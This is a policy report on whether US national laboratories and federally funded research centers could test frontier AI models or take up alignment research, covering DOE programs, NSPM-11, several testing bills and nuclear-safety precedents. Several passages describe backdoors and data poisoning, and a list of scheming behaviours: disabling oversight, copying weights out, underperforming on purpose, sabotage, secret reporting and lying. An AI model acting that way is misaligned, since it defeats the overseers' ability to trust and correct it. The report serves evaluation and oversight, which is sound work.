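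DOE has wanted to close this gap for some time. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described FASST, an initiative in which the 17 laboratories would work with universities and companies to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems. If Genesis achieves something similar, the laboratories would have capable models of their own to examine. They would also need to train those models to refuse dangerous requests, because *SciTrust 2.0* suggests that scientific data alone does not teach models to do so.

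### Argonne's catalogue of threats

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), a paper from Argonne, examines what could go wrong when language models run experiments themselves. It sorts the threats into those that arise while a scientist is using a model and those that someone plants during training. For instance, an attacker might overload a shared supercomputer with a malformed file, or feed a model false data so that it recommends an unsafe alloy.

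Chaturvedi and colleagues' main finding is that few tests exist for these threats. Common benchmarks check general facts or social stereotypes and would not reveal a dangerous laboratory procedure. For attacks that plant false data or hidden triggers in scientific models, they found almost no formal benchmarks. They propose using groups of AI agents to generate new tests, and protecting scientific systems with three layers: continuous red-teaming, a separate safety model that checks the messages between agents, and controls on what enters and leaves the system. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs safer for scientific applications* reports that the work was on the program of a June 2026 workshop. The three-layer defense is still a concept. Their paper shows three commercial models responding to harmful requests, but these are single demonstrations, and one of the models is the very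 old GPT-3.5.

Two of the threats, poisoned training data and hidden triggers, are closely related to alignment. The paper cites a study in *Nature Medicine* which found that replacing 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation could make it give harmful advice while still passing standard medical exams. Similarly, a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or chemical name. Ordinary tests miss both problems, as they would miss a bad goal that a model had developed by itself, and some of the same methods might detect all three.

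Chaturvedi and colleagues use three headings: reliability (accurate and reproducible answers), safety (preventing accidental harm), and security (protection from malicious people). A model that knew the right answer and deliberately gave a wrong one, with no attacker involved, does not fit comfortably under any of them.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

Under the research clause in the White House memorandum, agencies "shall prioritize" research and development on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections." They must also develop capabilities and best practices to stay ahead in this field, if Congress provides the money. The clause applies to agencies in general, so DOE must follow it, but it has no deadline, budget or reporting requirement.

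NSPM-11 defines all four terms. The table compares them with questions that alignment researchers ask.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Related alignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does the model do its job when nobody is checking? |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for | Do the aims it learned in training carry over to new situations? |
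| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Can developers give a model the aims they intend? |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Can people limit the damage if its aims are wrong? |

Steerability is the closest to alignment, and the phrase "shape the internal behavior of a system" resembles how alignment researchers talk. Under this definition, a laboratory could easily justify studying how training affects a model's aims.

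One difference is whose objectives count. Alignment researchers usually start with what the developer intends. NSPM-11 refers only to "a given set of objectives", and it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with mass surveillance, and an agency with lawful authority asks for that help. The refusal means the developer's alignment training worked, but the agency could reasonably complain that the model is not steerable. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over restrictions of this kind four months before NSPM-11.

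The definitions also don't mention finding out whether a model is hiding something. Monitoring "operation and outcomes" works well if bad aims lead to visibly bad results, but a model that deliberately does poorly on a test produces an ordinary low score. An official could read "operation" broadly enough to include what happens inside the model, so that interpretability research qualifies. But the research clause in Memorandum 25 named both interpretability and DOE, and the new clause names neither. NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response has a similar gap. It covers lost data and degraded performance, including from malfunctions and attacks, so a model acting on its own aims would have to count as a malfunction to be covered.

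Still, the memorandum creates a practical need for research, because it requires every AI system the national security agencies adopt to be designed to have all four properties, and nobody can reliably confirm that a frontier model is steerable. Shanahan, a specialist quoted in Breaking Defense, said NSPM-11 was not "a dramatic break" with the Biden policy and that it emphasized "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability." CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, has also published *Off Target* (2026), a working paper entirely on alignment problems in national security.

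### The argument from existing defense rules

Before NSPM-11, Pistillo and Stix (2025) argued in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that the Pentagon's own rules already required alignment testing. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning pursuing unintended aims while hiding those aims or the model's true abilities. They addressed their memorandum to the people the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told to revise the rules: defense and intelligence officials and the Commerce Department's standards and testing staff.

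The argument starts from two principles in defense guidance. AI must be "reliable", meaning it dependably does what it is designed to do and nothing undesirable, and "governable", meaning people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A scheming model would violate both. It might deliberately fail a test, send secret information to people without clearances, or interfere with attempts to shut it down. An agency that has not tested for scheming therefore cannot know that it is meeting its own standards.

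Pistillo and Stix accept that no test can prove a model reliable. They compare their proposal to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. Agencies would test for at least eight kinds of behavior:

- disabling oversight
- trying to copy its own weights elsewhere
- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task
- secretly reporting information to others
- gaming the measure of success
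- secretly using tools that are off limits
- lying intentionally

Because such tests can miss something, agencies would also check their safeguards with "control evaluations", in which human testers play a misaligned model and try to cause harm despite the monitoring and restrictions. The results mean little unless the testers are at least as good at this as the model could be.

Testing would begin in a controlled environment. A model that did well could move on to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information, such as document automation, and later to more sensitive tasks. If the model did something suspicious, testers could save the situation and rerun it thousands of times in simulation to see what the model might have done next. Before testing, agencies would decide how much bad behavior they could accept, which for a weapon might be none. They might be more tolerant if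 testers had given the model a bad goal and urged it on, and much less tolerant if the model had developed one by itself.

The memorandum also suggests enforcing this through other transaction agreements rather than waiting for new rules. These are flexible contracts exempt from many of the normal purchasing regulations, and the Pentagon used them in mid-2025 to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes. The Pentagon could include passing the scheming tests in its definition of a successful prototype, and a company whose model failed would not get the larger production contract. Pistillo and Stix note that DOE can sign such agreements too, and that similar recommendations could apply there.

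The legal argument is persuasive, because the official definitions of "reliable" and "governable" do not depend on why a model misbehaves. Ordinary testing might not catch a scheming model, because it assumes that the model is trying to do well. The evidence that scheming is a practical problem is weaker. Pistillo and Stix concede that researchers had seen it mostly in controlled settings where they gave the model a conflicting goal, with only preliminary evidence of it arising otherwise. They also concede that current models may not pose an imminent danger. Models were also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes realistic tests harder to build. Apollo Research specializes in this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in agencies adopting the proposal.

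Pistillo and Stix write in the memorandum that companies will probably never release the models they build specially for classified work, so independent researchers will have no chance to find faults in them. They do not connect this to the national laboratories, but anyone who checks such a model will need a clearance, a secure computer and knowledge of how to test for scheming. The weapons laboratories have the clearances and the secure computers, but their published work gives little sign that they know how to test for scheming.

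### Who pays for the research

DOE pays for some research on reliability. The notice on *SciTrust 2.0* states that the Oak Ridge team worked under the laboratory's DOE contract and used its supercomputing facility. The military also pays for some. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* credits support from the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in the field.

There is much less evidence of funding for alignment research. Livermore leads ten projects in the first phase of the Genesis Mission and contributes to 19 others. It says the ten cover high-performance computing, fusion energy, Earth systems, materials, biology, quantum technologies and fundamental physics. None of these subjects is alignment, although a computing project could easily include work on whether its AI agents follow instructions. The Department of Energy, in a general description of its AI work, acknowledges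 that AI can produce "incorrect, unverifiable, and potentially harmful outputs", but it treats this as a reason to understand and reduce risks in general and does not mention a model's aims.

It is unclear whether DOE funds alignment research under another name. Detailed budgets, the full text of the Genesis funding calls and the laboratories' job advertisements would be better evidence than lists of subjects. For example, an advertisement for someone to study deception in language models would show that a laboratory intended to do this work and had money for it. Small projects could also be hidden in laboratory-directed research funds.

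Even a modest budget would improve the work. Herron and colleagues ran each experiment four times on the open models but only once on o4-mini and Claude, because of the price of access. A single run cannot show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Studies of deception usually need many attempts, since the behavior may be rare.

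## Could these centers act as independent judges of frontier models?

Since 2025, members of Congress and policy groups have proposed giving the centers a larger role in judging frontier models. Under one plan, defense centers would run tests for the National Security Agency. Another would create a mandatory testing program in the Department of Energy (DOE). The leading bills of late 2026 favor the Commerce Department instead. The centers take very little money from AI companies, so they have less reason than private auditors to please a developer. But they depend on their sponsoring agencies, and the DOE laboratories now work closely with the companies whose models they would judge.

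### Defense centers as testers for the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, NSA helps write the classified cyber benchmark, and its director makes the final decision on which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. NSA could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also cannot see what the agency is testing or confirm that it treats every company alike, so they have less reason to join a voluntary system.

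Liu proposes that the Defense Department use FFRDCs as outside assessors. The memo names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies that the order puts in charge write the benchmark, as they do now.
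2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the job to a center, and the developer gives that center access.
3. The center tests the model on an isolated system and keeps complete logs. It might also check whether the model's safeguards survive repeated jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around its restrictions.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report, with a verdict of "exceeds threshold," "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold" on each standard.
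5. The NSA director considers the report and decides.

The memo sometimes calls the centers assessors of the government's "evaluation standards," but in these steps the centers test models while the agencies still write the standards. A separate team running the tests could notice a faulty setup or unequal treatment of two companies. It might not notice that the benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack unless someone also asked it to review the benchmark. The plan therefore solves only part of the problem Liu describes.

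It would not make the system much more open, either. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but also keeps the public from learning how models score. A classified report from an FFRDC would have the same drawback.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations annually at first. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from its centers. The federation calls the staffing figure "very general and hypothetical" because the department does not publish how it divides staff time among the centers.

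The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, has only $10 million a year, so even the lower annual figure would triple its budget. Liu argues against using CAISSI partly because it has too little money to test models quickly enough. That reason is weak, since Congress could give CAISSI the money that the plan would spend on FFRDCs. Liu's other reason, that the executive order keeps authority with national security agencies, is stronger because CAISSI would need access to NSA's classified benchmark.

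Liu models the plan on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Accredited assessors test a cloud company's security and write a report, and then an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The cloud company normally hires and pays its own assessor. An FFRDC working at government expense would be more independent of the developer than such an assessor is of its client.

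### A compulsory program in the Department of Energy

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Energy Secretary to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations per second, would take about 29 days to do that many. The secretary could propose a different definition of which systems are covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

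Developers would have to take part in the program and give DOE whatever it requested to run it, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could sell or release a covered system, or publish its weights, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, and the bill sets no maximum. But a developer that complied could still release a model that did badly in testing, because the bill does not require a passing result.

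Besides testing for weapons and hacking risks, DOE would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control and "scheming behavior," such as a model hiding its true capabilities and objectives. With the weights and training data, testers could retrain a model or examine its internal workings to look for such behavior. Of the proposals in this section, this one would involve DOE most in alignment research.

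The bill does not name the national laboratories, but they would probably do much of the testing because DOE has few other places with the necessary staff and computers. The program would also have to arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations," in which the testers presumably would not know whose model they had. Both duties apply only "to the extent feasible," so DOE could decide they were impractical.

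The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, supports the bill in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it inside the company. The bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, so DOE might argue that it could ask for information earlier. Still, the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

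### Requests from the Senate

In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the chair of the White House task force and the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want CAISSI, DOE and the national laboratories to be able to "independently test advanced AI models for serious national security risks." Under their proposal, qualified third parties would test models too. "Independently" seems to mean without relying on the developers' own results. The letter is only a request, so it gives the laboratories no new money or powers.

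Six days earlier, Cantwell had published a legislative framework under which the standards agency NIST would set safety standards, and the government and third parties would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide on how the government and third parties might divide the tests. The aide said national security experts might be needed to test whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon, while a third party might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

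This division matches the laboratories' published record, which contains a lot on security and very little on deception. It would also reinforce that record, because if Congress paid the laboratories for weapons tests and paid others to study deception, the laboratories would have little reason to hire alignment researchers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated in November, would have the laboratories work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to define a common set of AI hazard levels, similar to the categories DOE already uses for nuclear hazards. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and the levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A separate team of federal examiners, stationed inside the companies, would check the safeguards. The laboratories could therefore contribute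 their technical knowledge without having to judge a particular company's model.

### The Commerce Department bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from the House and Senate. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

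Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on private "independent verification organizations" to do the checking.

These plans barely mention the national laboratories. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention them, and neither do Hashim and colleagues in their comparison. Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applicants for a license as a verification organization would have to disclose their funding sources and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. The bill's definitions and licensing rules do not name DOE or its laboratories, but they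 allow subcontractors and expert panels that would advise the Commerce Department on particular catastrophic risks. Laboratory scientists would be natural members of a panel on nuclear risks.

The ban on competing with private firms would probably keep a national laboratory from applying for a license itself, but it probably wouldn't stop MITRE or RAND from applying through their operations outside their FFRDCs.

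| Proposal | Who tests | Part for the centers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists memo | Defense FFRDCs | Test models and report | NSA decides whether a model is covered; release stays voluntary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | DOE | Not named, but probably large | The developer, once it has complied |
| Cantwell-Rounds letter | CAISSI, DOE, laboratories and third parties | National laboratories test for national security risks | Not a bill |
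| November framework | Federal examiners inside companies | National laboratories help set hazard levels | Not a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | None announced | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organizations | None announced | Government must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organizations | None announced | Government can block dangerous models |

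Some policy groups doubt that private organizations could do this work soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government must supply them first and hand them over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than new private assessors could. It also warns that if developers may release a model once a deadline passes, the requirement is effective only to the extent that the government can finish its tests on time. Both papers' arguments support public testing in general, which the government could provide by expanding CAISSI, using the existing centers, or both.

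These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate committee that would handle much of this legislation. She has already asked for a larger role for the laboratories, so a new version could easily include one.

### Independence from developers

Liu concludes from the federal rules on FFRDCs' objectivity and outside work that the centers have no stake in whether a particular model ends up above the threshold. A private auditor, by contrast, may want the model's developer to hire it again.

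The memo's claim that companies cannot fund an FFRDC that assesses their models is too strong, since cooperative research agreements allow such funding. But businesses supply so little of FFRDCs' research money that losing all income from AI companies would barely affect a center's budget.

The centers also have secure buildings and cleared staff, which a new organization would need years to acquire. But they would still need to build secure testing infrastructure, including graphics processors and isolated networks, which accounts for 12 to 18 staff-years in Liu's estimate.

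The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal for a new center, expresses less confidence in existing ones. It describes the Software Engineering Institute, one of Liu's four candidates, as focused on defense rather than the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The two documents partly address different tasks. A center with long experience in cybersecurity could probably run a fixed set of hacking tests within months, but it might have to hire people with the skills to judge a model's general safety.

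### Control by the sponsor

Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would choose a center, pay it and receive its report. NSA is part of that department and sponsors the IDA center on Liu's list. If that center did the testing, it would be checking the work of the agency that funds it. Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE would be more distant from NSA, though not from the department.

The Pentagon has its own interests in the results. It buys AI models from several developers, and it spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the "supply chain risk" label. If a defense center found an Anthropic model too dangerous for normal release, the company's supporters would suspect the Pentagon's influence, and critics would suspect it too if the center cleared a model the Pentagon badly wanted to use. Both suspicions would remain even though the center takes no money from developers.

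A sponsor can influence a center without changing its conclusions, by choosing the questions or by no longer assigning a type of work. The National AI Laboratory proposal cites an expert panel at IDA, which found that the best sponsors set "the what" and let laboratories determine "the how." For example, NSA might ask a center whether a frontier model could break into a power company's network, and let the center devise the tests. A government benchmark gives the center less freedom, because the agencies have already decided how to measure the answer.

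Sponsors also decide whether to renew a center's agreement. The National AI Laboratory proposal mentions concerns about how openly agencies conduct their renewal reviews and how seriously they consider alternatives. Weak reviews are bad for taxpayers, but they may make a center more independent, because a center that expects almost automatic renewal has less to fear from reporting an unwelcome finding. However, a sponsor can cut funding for a particular project much more easily than it can refuse to renew the whole agreement.

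Conflict-of-interest rules for individual employees can also vary by agency. In a 2008 report on FFRDC management, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense and Homeland Security departments specified which personal conflicts of interest their contractors' policies had to address, but DOE did not. DOE may have changed its rules since then, but the example is relevant to AI because a tester might own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Any law that made the laboratories judges of frontier models would need to cover both kinds of conflict.

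### Pressure and disagreement

Sponsors have interfered with laboratories' findings before. In 2018 a researcher at DOE's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, presented early results from a study of the country's power grids. The results suggested that stronger connections between the eastern and western grids would save money and reduce coal use. The Trump administration was then trying to protect the coal industry. Peter Fairley reported in *The Atlantic* in 2020 that DOE officials objected to the presentation and that the laboratory then held back the study. A version of it eventually came out.

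Fairley reconstructed these events from internal emails and interviews about an unclassified project. A journalist would have much more trouble finding out that a classified test of an AI model had produced a result at all. An official who disliked the result could also delay the report for legitimate-sounding reasons, such as a disagreement over how much of it was secret.

Centers do sometimes contradict their sponsors. In 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Congress called for an independent study. IDA carried it out and concluded in 1990 that the V-22 would be more cost-effective than the helicopters that might replace it. Cheney still opposed the program, but its supporters in Congress used the study to defend it, and the Marine Corps eventually put the aircraft into service.

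IDA depended on the Defense Department for most of its work, so the case shows that an FFRDC can disagree with its sponsor on a major decision. But Congress had asked for the study and expected to see the answer, so the department could not quietly ignore it. Two cases cannot show how often sponsors interfere or centers resist, and unsuccessful attempts at pressure may leave no public record. They do suggest that a center is safer when someone besides its sponsor expects the report.

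Liu's plan has no such recipient. The center would report to its sponsor, and the NSA director would use the report to make a decision. A simple improvement would be to send the same classified report to the congressional intelligence committees. Members could then ask why the director had overruled a finding, without revealing to the public which attacks the benchmark contained.

### Judging a partner's model

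Ties to AI companies are a more serious problem for the DOE laboratories than for the four defense centers. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore use the companies' models in their own research, and the Genesis Mission relies partly on computing and model access that industry contributes.

None of this is a fee for a favorable test result. But suppose Livermore found a new Claude model too dangerous to release while thousands of its own scientists were waiting for it and DOE was negotiating with Anthropic over the next Genesis project. The laboratory's managers would have reasons to ask for another round of tests. Under a voluntary system, a company that felt badly treated could also stop giving the laboratory early access to its models.

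Moving the job to another laboratory would not help much, since all 17 belong to the Genesis consortium. A compulsory program would help more, because a developer could no longer punish a tester by withholding the model. The blind evaluations in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could also address the conflict, although testers might recognize a model from its writing style or from how it answers questions about itself.

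Close contact also has benefits. Los Alamos has run o3 on its own machines for more than a year, so its staff probably know more about how the model behaves in daily scientific work than an auditor who had access to it for 30 days. The partner laboratory could design the tests and a defense center could run them, which would make use of this knowledge while limiting the conflict of interest.

### What the proponents reply

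Liu anticipates several of these objections. GAO has criticized oversight failures, contracts awarded without competition, and "mission creep," in which a center gradually takes on work outside its original purpose. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost, which do not significantly reduce a center's technical capacity or the quality of its work. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether Lincoln Laboratory can run a cyber test, but it does not address the worry about pressure from a sponsor, which is a governance problem that could affect the result.

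The memo's other reply is more convincing. It concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated," but today the agency that helps set the standard also decides which models meet it. An outside center would at least provide a written record from people who do not work in the director's office. An NSA director could still reject a finding, but would have to do so knowing that the center had complete logs.

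The National AI Laboratory proposal would create a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department, avoiding both NSA and DOE. The lab would evaluate models for security problems and do technical research on interpretability, robustness and control. As an FFRDC, it could pay more than the civil service. According to the proposal, senior AI researchers in industry earn at least five times the civil service pay cap for most employees. The lab could also let its researchers publish. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A larger one might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

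Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how quickly models are improving. The new laboratory would also have its own conflict of interest, because under the proposal it would both test models and support exports of American AI and promote the adoption of American products abroad. If its researchers found a serious flaw in a leading American model, publishing the result could hurt the sales their sponsor was trying to increase.

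## Would the centers take up alignment research if the state ran frontier AI?

Proposals to have the centers evaluate frontier models all assume that private companies will keep building the models, but some writers expect the government to take over. In the scenario that matters most for alignment research, the government builds the most advanced models itself, or controls the companies that do, and keeps the models secret. Universities and nonprofits could no longer test them, and the developers' own researchers could no longer publish what they learned. Anyone who studied the models' behavior would need a clearance. The national laboratories and other FFRDCs already employ many cleared scientists, so they are natural candidates to take up alignment research.

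### Forecasts and proposals

The US government has no project to build frontier AI as of December 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One common argument for government involvement is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company.

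*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the government will take control of frontier AI gradually. It calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. If this prediction is right, the companies would probably keep their own alignment teams, and the laboratories would have less reason to start their own.

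*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a single government project might work, without recommending one. The president might start it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control scarce supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. If the project took most of the available AI chips, companies would remain private but could not train rival models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this use of the act is contested.

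In this plan, the alignment researchers work inside the project, with a separate team for each line of research because nobody knows which will succeed. A civilian board of technical experts, empowered by Congress, must approve each major step, such as starting a large training run or using a new model within the project, and the technical teams must show the board that the step is safe.

A DOE laboratory would instead develop ways to check whether countries are complying with a treaty that limits AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. Its scientists might learn to detect an undeclared data center from a distance, or an unauthorized training run from its electricity use. They would not need the models, so they could work outside the core project under looser security. Alignment research would therefore continue under state control,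 but not at an existing center.

Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, proposes a larger role for DOE. His *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024) argues that a DOE initiative could help develop AI as well as safety and governance mechanisms against its misuse. He also notes that industrial companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide did much of the work of the Manhattan Project under government supervision, and that DOE still runs its laboratories this way. An AI project could use the same arrangement, with the government owning the site and the models and a company such as OpenAI or Google running the project under contract. Its alignment teams would then be working at a national laboratory from the start.

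The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argues for more open-ended research by the state. Companies mostly train models they can sell, which leaves many other kinds unexplored. The government could pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value and learn what models can do years before those models become economical. The foundation estimated that GPT-4 cost at most $200 million to train and that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 such runs. Training a frontier model now costs much more, so the same money would buy far fewer runs.

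Other writers disagree about whether the project should be national, or should exist at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at highly secure sites. An article in Lawfare opposes a secretive, centralized project because it would concentrate power and undermine public trust.

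### Five reasons to expect only security testing

The centers' record so far suggests that if the state ran frontier AI, they would keep testing models for weapons and hacking risks and leave alignment research to others. There are five main reasons to expect this, though state control would weaken some.

Sponsors decide what a center works on, and apart from NSPM-11's unfunded request for research on steerable AI, they have mostly asked for security testing. But a government that owned the models would have different needs. Today, if a model falsely reports that it has finished a task, its developer has to deal with the problem. If the government had built the model and was using it to plan military operations, officials would have a strong reason to pay someone to find the cause. They might still give the work to the project's own staff, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

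The centers would also have to hire, since few of their scientists have published on deception or unintended aims in AI models, and they would struggle to match the pay at AI companies. DOE generally grants clearances only to US citizens, which excludes many people in the field. A state takeover would reduce the competition for researchers, because private companies could no longer offer them the most advanced models to study. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that many or even most of the companies' employees might be in the government project by then, and a laboratory outside the project would have to borrow them.

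State control would make the biggest difference to the laboratories' access to models. Today a developer can refuse to share its weights and training data. A government that owned them could send a copy to Los Alamos, which has already run o3 on a closed network. But a secret project would probably divide up its knowledge so that no single person could give everything away, and its managers might see a team at another site as one more risk of theft. They might let the laboratory query the model but not retrain it or examine its internal workings. Treaty verification is appealing partly because a laboratory could do it without any access to the models.

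The laboratories have far less computing power than the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer at Livermore that led the TOP500 ranking in 2025, draws about 30 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth as much. A laboratory could not train a competitive frontier model on it.

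Many alignment experiments need much less computing than that, because they use a model that someone else has trained. El Capitan could also do a fairly large training run. It has about 44,000 processors, and if each sustained 400 trillion calculations per second, the machine would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after about 65 days. The weapons program would have to give up its best computer during that time. A government that had taken over frontier AI would also control the private data centers and could reserve part of them for a laboratory.

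The remaining reason is cultural. The centers are good at measurement, which suits security testing. Alignment researchers often don't know what to measure, and may spend a year finding out they asked the wrong question. A laboratory that depends on its sponsor's money may avoid such projects, though it can pay for small ones from laboratory-directed research funds. But weapons laboratories have done this kind of research. In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia found that they could not measure the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, and began to study how weapons fail.

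### Sandia's research on accidental detonation

Early atomic bombs were unlikely to explode by accident because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, new weapons had the material sealed inside, and their safety depended on switches and similar devices. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that one bomb had four safety devices, and that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch in its safe position, prevented an explosion. On other flights, short circuits or human error had turned on switches of this kind.

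Officials had no consistent standard for how small the risk should be. Some calculated it for one weapon and others for the whole stockpile, and some for a year and others for a weapon's lifetime. These differences matter a great deal. In a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, a risk of one in a million per weapon each year would mean about a 1 percent chance of an accidental explosion every year. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set limits that are still essentially in force:

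| Situation | Event to prevent | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Fire, crash or other accident, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per accident |
| Something sets off the weapon's ordinary explosives at one point | Nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

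At about the same time, Sandia set up a safety department, which concluded that nobody could check such small probabilities against experience. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), 23 weapons had been in fires without a nuclear detonation. That record is consistent with a risk as high as 12 percent per fire. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below one in a million, the engineers would have needed about three million fires without a detonation.

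They decided to find out how the parts of a weapon behave in an accident. When they burned and crushed components, many of their assumptions turned out to be wrong. Circuit boards melted and made new electrical connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. By 1972 the engineers had developed a new approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which has four principles:

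- **Isolation:** A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that detonate the weapon.
- **Incompatibility:** The arming signal can pass through the barrier only by way of switches called strong links, which respond to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One needs a code from the crew, and another needs the motion of a real flight toward a target.
- **Inoperability:** A part that is essential for detonation, called a weak link, fails at a lower temperature than the barrier and the strong links. In a fire, the weapon stops working before its protection does.
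- **Independence:** The protective parts should not all fail for the same reason.

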